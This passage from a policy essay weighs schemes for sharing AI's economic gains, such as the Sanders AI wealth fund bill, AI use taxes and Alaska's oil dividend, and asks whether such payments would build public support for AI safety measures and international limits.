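Companies would continue to owe shares after the initial transfer, although Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax. Whenever a company later issued shares, including to employees, it would owe the Treasury a matching number, so the public's half could not shrink. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the government would take half of the AI part only. A company just below the threshold, with $199 million in AI receipts, would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would lose half its equity, so some firms would have good reason to stop growing or to split up.

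The courts might not accept a tax of this kind. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* points out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, and argues that shares are no different. Opponents would probably reply that taking half a company is a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

The Treasury would hold the shares in a trust fund run by a seven-member commission. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by House and Senate leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the shares and send directors to each company's board.

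Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on June 18, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. PolicySoup's *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity* lists it as still in committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Republican control ends in January 2027, after the Democrats' victories in November, but the bill will lapse then too, because unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

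Trump likes the general idea of a public stake in the AI giants, and told reporters in June that it would make Americans rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). But the stakes under discussion were between 1% and 5%, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that he had voluntary deals in mind.

### Where does the $7 trillion come from?

A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values his proposed fund at $7 trillion "at current valuations", enough for a 5% yearly dividend of more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the United States has about 342 million people. But neither the press release nor the bill lists the companies counted in the $7 trillion or their values.

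If the fund's $7 trillion is half of what the companies are worth, together they are worth $14 trillion. Some news reports describe the tax as falling on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Those three would have to be worth an average of nearly $4.7 trillion each to produce the fund by themselves, but half of OpenAI would have been worth only $426 billion at its March valuation, about 6% of the fund. Because the bill also covers chips and data centers, most of the $7 trillion probably comes from companies that sell or rent out computing power. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), uses a value of $5 trillion for the chipmaker Nvidia as an example. Half of that would supply more than a third of the fund. It is not known how the senator's staff valued the AI businesses inside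 Google or Amazon, which have no market price because they have never traded separately.

The value might also fall once the law passed. The public's directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and investors would pay less for shares in a company run that way. The public would have paid nothing for its shares, so in that sense the press release is right that AI companies, not the government, would bear the loss if they lose value. But the yearly dividend is a percentage of the fund's value and would fall with it.

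### Can shares pay for checks?

The fund's $7 trillion would be in shares, and under the bill payouts could not require the commission to sell them, so the $350 billion would have to come mainly from dividends. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive that much. Many fast-growing companies pay no dividend because they spend what they earn on expansion. If dividends averaged 1% of a company's value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person. The commission might choose to sell some shares to make up the difference, but that would shrink the public's stake.

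Congress would also have to approve the spending. The bill only authorizes Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund a year, after running costs, on direct payments or on services such as health care, education and housing. First-year payments could therefore be at most $1,000 a person, and only if Congress spent the full 5% on checks.

The table applies the same method to several cases. It assumes that all the money goes to direct payments, although some schemes would spend it in other ways.

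| Case | Yearly total | Per person | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, paying out 4% | $1.7 billion | $5 | $13 |
| 5% of $14 trillion in AI companies, paying out 4% | $28 billion | $82 | $210 |
| Half of three developers worth $1 trillion each (invented), paying out 5% | $75 billion | $220 | $560 |
| Sanders fund of $7 trillion, with dividends of 1% | $70 billion | $200 | $530 |
| Sanders fund of $7 trillion, paying out 5% | $350 billion | $1,020 | $2,630 |
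| 3% tax on $200 billion of AI revenue (invented) | $6 billion | $18 | $45 |

A payment of $2,630 would matter to a household living on $25,000 a year, but it would not replace a lost wage. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, so even the full $350 billion is less than 3% of their earnings. If AI took over more than that share of paid work, the fund could not make up the loss unless AI companies had become much more valuable. The best argument for holding shares instead of collecting a fixed sum is that this might well happen, since a company whose product can do the work of millions of people should be worth a great deal.

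### Taxes on the use of AI

A tax on AI use would raise money from the first year, whether or not AI companies paid dividends. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar proposed one to fund jobs programs for affected workers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes the House bill that Casar introduced with Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. A major AI company would pay the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or 3% of its revenue from AI services. These rates would rise automatically as unemployment climbed above 5%. The government would spend the money creating jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. Warren has also called for a tax based partly on the energy that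 data centers use.

The automatic rise is the bill's main attraction, because Congress would not have to agree on a new tax in the middle of a crisis. But unemployment is a crude trigger, because it rises in any recession, whatever the cause, and does not count people who give up looking for work or take a worse job.

The starting rates would pay for few of the jobs needed if unemployment rose. If the industry's taxable revenue were $200 billion, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment puts about 1.7 million people out of work. Employing all of them at that wage would cost $102 billion, half of the industry's revenue in this example. The tax could cover that cost only if AI revenue grew enormously. With revenue of $2 trillion, a rate of about 5% would be enough.

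Some of the people who would pay such taxes support them. Dario Amodei has suggested that the government could take 3% of the revenue from AI model use and redistribute it, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10% tax on its token use. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they support the bills in Congress. The Casar bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

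### What has Anthropic actually proposed?

Anthropic published its own plan in June 2026, with responses for three levels of labor market disruption from AI. The levels begin at unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" rate, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic AI Disruptions* (2026). Unemployment was then 4.3%, close to the first level. The plan applies to the United States, but Anthropic intends the principles behind it to be global.

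Anthropic's plan introduces large-scale sharing at its highest level. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment* quotes the plan's options for raising money, which include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use. The money could pay for a basic income or a wealth fund. Anthropic wrote that it was "less certain about the right answers here" and did not commit to any of these options. Axios reported that the company has also backed investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Without rates or amounts, nobody can calculate what any of these proposals would pay.

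The Sanders bill names Anthropic as a supporter of an AI wealth fund. The summary released with the bill cites an earlier collection of policy ideas, which Anthropic had introduced with a warning that they were not necessarily its own positions. Anthropic's firmest financial commitment is the $200 million described in its *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). That money pays for research into such policies, not for the policies themselves.

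### Sharing money and sharing control

The Windfall Clause and the taxes on AI use would share money without giving the public control over the companies' decisions. OpenAI's offer would do nearly the same, because a shareholder with 5% of the votes is outvoted whenever the others agree. Only the Sanders bill would give the public real power inside the companies. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a decision that needs a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one.

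Critics from both left and right think that ownership would corrupt the government's judgment. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) summarizes the objection of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, that a referee with money on the game can't be neutral. Sanders and Schneier, who share Bernie Sanders's aims, cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. Similarly, a government that owned half of Nvidia would have a financial interest in selling more chips.

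The size of the temptation depends on the scheme. If a safety measure lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and a dividend of $1,020 a person would fall by about $100, which voters would notice. If the same measure reduced taxable AI revenue by 10%, from $200 billion to $180 billion, a 3% tax would raise $600 million less, or under $2 a person. A government can own shares and avoid depending on the companies it regulates by having its fund sell most of its AI shares and buy other assets, as OpenAI's paper seems to allow. But the public would then miss much of the gain if AI companies kept growing.

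The bill addresses the conflict of interest by making public safety one of the commission's five goals, along with worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors could pursue these goals at the expense of profit without fear of a lawsuit from other shareholders. These provisions are stronger than Norway's example would suggest, but they would work only if seven political appointees chose safety over a larger dividend year after year. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* makes the opposite complaint, that government directors would slow innovation, though that is a reason for people who want AI to slow down to support the bill.

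OpenAI's offer has attracted more suspicion, partly because it came while the White House was restricting the release of GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favor. *Prospect* suggests that Altman might consider 5% a bargain if it protected OpenAI from regulation. Nobody has produced evidence that this was the motive. But whatever Altman intended, the government would have an incentive to approve releases, because it would profit from the same models its officials review for safety.

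Sanders and Schneier would therefore pursue the two goals separately. They would share the money through taxes, such as Warren's on energy. For control, they propose a public option, in which public institutions build and run AI models that private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss researchers trained on appropriately licensed data, using public supercomputers. They concede that its performance doesn't seriously compete with that of the best private models, but they rate it far higher on transparency and respect for copyright.

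People would benefit from a public AI option by using it, or because private companies improved their own products to compete, but it would not pay a dividend. It is a weak safety measure because a good public model doesn't stop a private developer from training a dangerous one. Sanders and Schneier present it as an addition to regulation, which would still have to prevent that.

### No payment for accepting a delay

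None of these schemes ties a payment to a safety measure. Extreme profits trigger the Windfall Clause, sales trigger the Sanders tax, and unemployment raises the rates in the Casar bill. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls its safety and economic proposals "two sides of the same challenge", but the proposals are separate documents, and a government could adopt either without the other. The closest to a link is a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt the construction of AI data centers until safeguards, including protections for workers, were in place. The bill doesn't pay people for the effects of the halt.

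Sanders connects his fund to the pace of AI, arguing in his press release that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". But his bill makes this harder by barring the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. If the commission told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models for the same 60 days, the companies could argue that it had broken this rule. It could slow down one company alone, but that company would lose customers to its rivals. Congress could fix this by adding a safety exception to the rule.

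Most of the schemes would also pay the least when a safety measure placed the greatest burden on people. During a long pause, AI share prices would probably fall and revenue would stop growing, so dividends and tax receipts would be lower. If the pause protected jobs, there would also be no rise in unemployment to justify raising the tax rates. A patient waiting longer for a treatment would receive a smaller check, or none. To compensate people for a delay, a fund would need to save money in good years and pay it out when a pause began, and no scheme proposed so far includes such a rule.

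## Would sharing AI's gains win support for safety measures?

Giving people a share of AI's gains might make them more willing to accept a safety measure, even if no payment is tied to that measure. The argument is that people who bear a burden and expect no gain will resist, and a share gives them a reason to want advanced AI's arrival to go well.

Accepting AI is different from accepting rules on it. Someone who receives a share of AI's gains may want it to arrive safely, but may also want it soon.

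### What a share does to self-interest

In the earlier inequality, *r* × *V* > *B* + *c*, an AI dividend raises both *V*, what a person would lose in a catastrophe, and *B*, the benefits a delay would postpone.

Suppose that someone will receive an AI dividend of $1,000 a year for 40 years (an invented figure), and that a safety measure lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The measure then protects an expected $800, which is 2% of the $40,000 total. If it also delays the dividend by four months, the person loses about $333, so the dividend strengthens the case for the measure. The dividend weakens the case if the delay is longer than about 2% of 40 years, or nearly 10 months. A one-year delay, for example, loses the person $1,000.

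A larger dividend would not change the break-even delay, because it raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion. But the break-even delay is shorter for older people. For someone with 10 years left to live, it is less than two and a half months, so a dividend is more likely to turn old people than young people against a delay.

A permanent cut in the dividend would cost the person more than a short delay. If the measure permanently reduced AI companies' profits by 10%, and the dividend fell by the same percentage, the person would lose $4,000 over 40 years, five times the amount protected by lowering the risk.

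Giving people a share of AI's gains could also weaken support for slowing AI among those who expect to lose from it. A worker who expects AI to cost them $20,000 a year in wages gains about $6,700 from a four-month delay. With a $1,000 annual dividend, the worker still gains about $6,300, so the dividend would hardly change their mind. It could matter more to someone who otherwise expected neither to gain nor to lose from AI, because the same delay would now cost them $333.

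### Does fear of job loss create demand for a share?

Most experiments have found that warning people about automation changes their policy views very little. If people resist when they expect only losses, these warnings should have made them demand compensation or limits on the technology. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three studies in which people learned how many jobs automation might destroy. Their views on trade and immigration did not change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), and neither did their views on redistribution, according to Ladreit's later review of this research, *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022).

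In Ladreit's own experiment, 2,977 Americans read a news story about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workers. One group read that machines would replace the workers, while the control group's version gave no reason for the layoffs. Reading about the machines did not raise support for retraining, financial help, regulation of firms or higher taxes on them. People who read about the machines worried more about American jobs in general, but not about their own, and were more likely to think the company's decision was justified.

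This experiment tests whether the cause of a layoff matters, not whether layoffs make people want help. Nearly 75% of the control group already supported retraining and financial help, which left limited room for an increase.

When warnings have an effect, they often increase support for restraining the technology. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Ladreit reviews another experiment, by Nicole Wu, in which a warning about automation increased demand for limits on companies' use of new technology.

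The effect may depend on how well people understand the threat. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about technology's impact on either routine or white-collar work. They expected the news to raise support for regulation, especially among people who did the kind of work it described. On average the effects were modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI. As AI becomes more familiar, more workers may respond this way.

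Information can also reassure people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on what automation was likely to do to the labor market. The findings reduced their concerns, but shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed before.

These results support only part of the argument's first step. Some people who feel threatened by AI want to restrain it, but few experiments suggest that they want a share of its profits instead. This may help safety measures, because a government could have these people's support without paying them.

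### Do visible gains change minds?

*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hearing about automation's benefits makes people accept it. The survey, run in March 2022, covered 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing a new computer-based technology. One group read only about the jobs and wages that workers would lose. Another read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices could fall. The largest group saw four tables of randomly varied figures for jobs, wages and prices.

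People then rated how fair the company's decision was, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.23 among those who read only about the costs, 3.68 among those who read a vague account of costs and benefits, and 3.37 among those who saw tables of figures. The vague account may have scored highest because people imagined larger benefits than the tables showed. In the average table, prices fell by about 21%, but the company lost 100 low-skilled workers and hired only 67 high-skilled ones.

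Price had the largest effect on how fair people rated the decision. The average rating was 3.52 when the product's price halved and 3.19 when it stayed the same. A lower price is a simple form of benefit-sharing, since everyone who buys the product gains. People also rated the decision as fairer when fewer workers lost their jobs, but higher wages for the skilled workers made no difference.

None of this changed which policies people wanted. Magistro and colleagues asked about eight policies, including retraining, a basic income, and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. For each policy, the average support of those who read only about costs differed from that of each other group by less than 0.07 points on the five-point scale. Retraining was the most popular policy in all three groups, averaging about 4.

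The result counts against the worry that people who see a benefit from AI will stop wanting rules on it, because automation seemed fairer but the automation tax was as popular as before. It also doesn't suggest that a share of the gains would increase support for rules. But none of the eight policies was a safety measure, and respondents read about a lower product price, not money they would receive themselves.

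Another experiment tested a direct payment, with equally modest results. Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, asked workers in nine countries to imagine that their employer was introducing a technology called Alpha. The researchers told some workers that they would get a bonus if Alpha made them more productive, and others that they would have a say in how the company used it. The bonus raised workers' average rating of Alpha's effect on their jobs from 3.20 to 3.25, about 7% of a standard deviation. Offering a say made no significant difference.

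Amazon sponsored the survey, though the researchers designed it independently. The bonus was uncertain and workers only read about it, so a real payment might do more to win support. A real offer of a say, which seemed to matter in the Spanish coal towns, might also do more.

### What working-class voters want

In June 2026, Working Families Power, an advocacy group that partners with the progressive Working Families Party, published a poll it had commissioned of 2,511 working-class registered voters. According to The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters*, the pollsters defined the working class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether people had savings or other support to fall back on if they lost their jobs. This definition is stricter than the usual one, which counts everyone without a college degree.

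In the poll, 73% were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, and 58% thought it would hurt working-class families overall. Common Dreams reports that 84% supported free training or education for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Rules requiring companies to share AI's productivity gains through higher pay, better benefits and shorter hours had 79% support. The least popular proposal, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to an unemployment fund, had 69% support.

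A group that campaigns for policies like these paid for the poll, and some questions were leading. For example, 73% agreed with a statement that began "AI should work for working people", which few people would want to dispute. But the majorities are large, and they are consistent with Magistro and colleagues' finding that retraining was more popular than taxing automation.

The poll shows that working-class voters want a share of AI's gains, but it does not show whether getting one would make them accept a safety measure. They also supported temporary limits on new data centers, so many of them seem to want both sharing and restraint. A politician who offered them a dividend in return for backing safety measures might be paying for support they would have given anyway.

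The sharing they favored also differs from a public wealth fund, because higher pay and shorter hours help people who keep their jobs but not those who lose them or weren't working already.

Battiston and colleagues found some support for a bargain that combines promoting AI with protecting workers. In late 2024 they offered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a choice of three petitions, for policies to promote automation and AI, to protect workers from them, or to do both. Nearly 43% of people said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the petition for both, 36% chose protection and 12% chose promotion. Because so few people acted on their stated intentions, a poll majority for sharing AI's gains may put little pressure on politicians.

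### Would people defend the industry that pays them?

The most serious objection to an AI dividend is that it would give citizens and their government a financial reason to oppose slowing down AI companies. In the earlier example of Bernie Sanders's proposed fund, a safety measure that lowered the value of AI companies by 10% would cost each person about $100 a year. The Alaska Permanent Fund is the best place to look for this effect, because it has turned oil wealth into payments to residents for more than 40 years.

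Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's income from oil and mineral leases. The state invests the money in a wide range of assets and pays a dividend to nearly all residents each year. The fund held $83 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That year it paid $1,000 each to more than 600,000 people, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

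The money matters most to poor households. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, cites a 2016 report that credited the dividend with keeping 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year.

Alaska's fund also holds far more per person than any American AI fund would at first. It has about $112,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, more than five times the $20,500 per American in Sanders's proposal. But its dividend is close to the $1,000 that Sanders promises, because legislators spend most of what they draw from the fund on public services.

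Alaskans seem to have grown attached to the dividend. In 1984, 71% would have preferred to end it rather than face new taxes, according to Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states prefer a basic income to lower taxes*. A 2017 survey of 1,004 voters, commissioned by the Economic Security Project, found deeper support for the dividend despite the prospect of higher taxes. But Americans for Prosperity's *New Poll Highlights Alaskans’ Opposition to New Taxes to Pay for Pensions* (2025) reports a poll, commissioned by an anti-tax group, that found opposition to new taxes. People probably like both the dividend and low taxes, so their answers depend on which one they are asked to give up.

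Views on spending also depend on the question. In a poll reported by BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, 55% of Alaskans supported capping the dividend to fix the state's budget. But in *Alaskan Opinions on Education*, from the Alaska Governor's Office, only 23% favored using the dividend to increase school funding.

Alaskans receive oil money, but many still want oil companies to pay more. In the BIEN poll, 54% supported reducing the state's tax credits for oil development and 32% opposed it. Members of AARP, an organization for older Americans, favored higher taxes on oil and gas companies by a margin of 39 points.

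These results are only weak evidence against the objection, because a higher oil tax brings in money that can pay for services and so protect the dividend. A limit on drilling would be more like an AI safety measure, because it would reduce the industry's output. No study seems to have measured whether the dividend makes Alaskans more opposed to such limits. The effect would be hard to measure because nearly everyone in the state receives the money, which leaves no comparison group.

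Alaska's dividend also depends less on oil than an AI dividend might depend on AI. Because the fund has invested its oil money elsewhere, a fall in oil production would reduce new deposits but not immediately lower the return on the existing $83 billion. A fund that held only AI shares would lose value as soon as investors expected a pause.

Alaskans' payments still depend partly on oil, however. In 2024 they received $1,702, partly because legislators had set aside surplus oil revenue for an extra payment, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). When people get a bonus from the government because an industry did well, they learn to hope that it does well again.

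### Promises that stop being useful

Governments often promise compensation before an economic change and withdraw it afterward. Magistro and co-authors call this a time-inconsistency problem in *The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, October 2025). Before a technology spreads, the people who will profit from it need political support, so they have good reason to promise help to those who will lose. Once the technology is in place, reversing it costs too much, and the winners have more power and no longer need the losers' agreement. The promised help is then underfunded or never arrives.

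A sincere promise can therefore still fail. Suppose an AI company offers the public 5% of its shares while it needs permission to release a model. Its successors will have less reason to be generous once the economy depends on their products. People who foresee this will give the offer less weight from the start, as many French respondents may have done with the carbon rebate.

Alaska shows how a public dividend can shrink gradually. Legislators have set the Permanent Fund dividend in budget negotiations since 2017, so it competes with schools, roads and pensions for money every year. In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 a person and the legislature approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history when adjusted for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but does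 not guarantee a dividend.

But Alaska's dividend has survived, unlike Austria's climate bonus and Canada's carbon rebate. Alaskans know what it is and notice when it shrinks. BIEN (2017) reports that a dispute over it reached the state's Supreme Court. Voters can defend a payment they know well, even if legislators can still reduce it.

A government could make its promise more credible by handing over the assets early, because taking back shares that people already hold in their own accounts is harder than cutting a payment from next year's budget. It could also make the safety measure and the payment expire together, so that legislators who wanted to renew the measure would have to renew the payment too. That would give recipients some lasting power, but a dispute over money could then end a measure that was preventing a catastrophe.

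Compensation also has to compete with other responses to job loss. In a November 2023 survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians cited in the essay, retraining was the most popular response overall, followed by regulation. Republicans favored restricting immigration over either, giving it average support of 4.0 out of 5. Politicians can often restrict immigration without new laws or much new spending, so they may offer restrictions instead of the help they promised. The essay also says that almost no one favors slowing AI. This was no longer true by 2026, when majorities in several polls said AI was developing too fast.

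Keeping a promise may win votes. The essay cites Yotam Margalit's finding that, during George W. Bush's presidency, the incumbent party did better in counties where a larger share of laid-off workers qualified for retraining. Those counties may have differed in other ways, but the result matches the Socialist gains in Spain's mining towns.

### When does a payment look like a bribe?

Some people would see an AI dividend as an attempt to buy their silence. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* asks whether the technology industry can prevent American populism by outlining a new social contract before the public has decided what it wants. People who suspect this motive might reject a payment they would have welcomed from someone else. Sam Altman's offer of shares met similar suspicion.

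Suspicion of payments is most reasonable when a company pays people to accept a danger it creates. Compensating people for what they lose because of a safety measure is different, because the measure makes them safer. For example, a town that loses tax revenue when a pause stops work on a data center has a fair claim to compensation, and it can accept the money without ignoring any risk.

Who sets the terms also matters. The working-class voters in the June poll supported rules that would force companies to share their gains. A voluntary gift that a company can withdraw is sometimes a bribe, and is easier to mistake for one when it isn't. If a law sets the amount and requires payments to everyone, including people who campaign against AI, companies can't use the money to reward their supporters.

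Limited evidence suggests that people don't always take offense at being offered money. When Armstrong and colleagues offered workers a bonus for using a new tool, the workers also became more optimistic that the technology would improve their job security, possibly because they saw the bonus as a sign that the company was doing well and valued them. But a payment connected with the risk of human extinction is very different, and people may find any sum insulting.

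### Payments that don't reward speed

A government could share AI's gains without giving people so much reason to oppose safety measures. The table uses invented figures to compare four designs, each of which would normally pay $1,000 a person every year. In this example, a safety measure lowers the value of AI companies by 10% and delays new models by four months. AI companies make up 30% of the broad market fund, other companies keep their value, and the supplement in the last row is $50 for each month of delay.

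| Design | Change in each person's payment | Who still loses from a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fund that holds only AI shares | −$100 | Recipients and the government |
| Broad market fund | −$30 | Recipients and the government, but less |
| Fixed payment from general taxes | none | The government, through lower tax revenue |
| Fixed payment with a supplement for delay | +$200 | The government, which pays the supplement |

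A broad market fund is closest to Alaska's approach. Its value would still rise if AI made other companies more profitable, so the public would get some of the gains. But AI companies make up a large part of the American stock market, so a fund that tracked that market would hold a lot of their shares. Investing around the world, or limiting the fund's AI shares, would make it depend even less on AI companies.

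A fixed payment removes recipients' financial stake in AI profits, but it would not grow if AI took over much of the economy, which is when they would need it most. Paying $1,000 a person would cost about $342 billion a year, which the finance ministry would have to fund even when a pause was reducing tax revenue. This would shift the conflict of interest from voters to officials, who would have a budgetary reason to avoid a pause.

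Only a supplement for delay would give people a direct reason to accept a safety measure. It adds to the left-hand side of the inequality whenever *B* and *c* rise on the right. The supplement for a four-month delay would cost about $68 billion, which the government would need to save in advance. If the supplement were too generous, people would profit from waiting and might demand a longer pause than safety required.

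The government would also need a clear definition of delay. A 60-day wait written into law is easy to verify. But when a developer postpones a model during a licensing review, officials could say the company wasn't ready. They would have a strong motive to do so, since each month of recognized delay would cost the government $17 billion.

No published experiment seems to have compared support for the same safety measure with and without any of these payments. The claim that sharing AI's gains would widen support for safety measures therefore rests mainly on evidence about other policies, and the experiments on automation suggest that the effect might be small.

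## Why would poorer countries accept limits on AI?

Most of the benefit-sharing schemes with definite terms would pay only Americans. If the leading AI states agreed to delay new models, people in India, Nigeria and Brazil would also have to wait, but they would get no dividend and no vote on the delay. The leading states would need some of these countries' cooperation, because a developer facing strict rules at home could move its work to a country without them.

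### More hope, or less worry?

In many surveys, people in middle-income countries view AI more favorably than people in rich ones. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In emerging economies, 57% trusted AI systems and 84% accepted their use, compared with 39% and 65% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more likely to report benefits from AI (82% versus 65%), according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Gillespie, who led the study, thinks AI is a bigger improvement on what people there already have. That is plausible, since a chatbot that answers medical questions is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor.

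A similar pattern appears in an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. But the share of Indians who felt nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country.

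Online surveys probably exaggerate optimism about AI in poorer countries. Stanford HAI warns that such surveys can include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, and that this happened in Gillespie's Nigerian sample. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between rich and poorer countries remained after adjusting for age and education. But that adjustment can't show what people who are offline think, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

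*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries. Pew interviewed people in person in most of the middle-income countries. The table shows the percentage of adults in nine of the 25 countries who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, equally concerned and excited, or more excited than concerned.

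| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 47 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 10 | 30 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 51 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 14 |
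| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 21 |

Among those who answered, 26% of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 51% of Americans. But few Indians were enthusiastic, and a quarter gave no answer. Fewer than half of Indians and Kenyans had heard anything about AI, so many of these opinions could change quickly. National income doesn't explain these differences, since Brazilians were about as worried as Americans, and South Koreans were the least worried of all.

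Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) also report in *Concern and excitement about AI* that, in about half of the countries, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. This is another reason to think online samples overstate hope. Experience with AI may also reduce hope. In Brazil, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, according to Gillespie and colleagues.

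People can be hopeful about AI and still want rules on it. In Gillespie's survey, 76% of people expected international laws on AI, including a clear majority in every country. But the question didn't mention any trade-offs, and when people had to choose between safety and innovation in the seven-country experiment, Indians only slightly preferred safety.

Who makes the rules also matters. In Poushter and colleagues' survey, 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% the United States and 27% China. An agreement between the United States and China would do the most to slow frontier AI, but it would come from the two least trusted of these three powers.

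### The fear of a frozen ranking

Governments outside the leading AI states have mostly asked for access to AI and a part in governing it, not for an end to safety rules. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body examined seven major international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. Only seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, belonged to none. That year, the African Union adopted an AI strategy focused on development. In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to be at the center of AI governance.

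India put development first when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was about AI safety. India organized its summit around "people, planet and progress", with one working group on safe and trusted AI and another on democratizing AI resources. The UN also has a slower process, open to every member state. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the dialogue's first sessions for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

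These demands come from a fear that limits will make the present ranking permanent. If training a model above a certain size required a license from the leading states, countries that already have such models would keep them, and the rest could never catch up. The fear has some basis in recent policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India and Brazil, while exempting 18 close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main provisions took effect. This quick reversal gives other governments reason to doubt any promise of access that depends on who is president.

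The main argument for accepting limits is that a catastrophe would spread beyond the country that caused it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use this to argue that even a superpower could gain from a pause. In their model, two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, which carries none. Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth 1. Losing without one is worth less, depending on how large the winner's advantage is, and a catastrophe hurts both states. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, each state does better by pausing.

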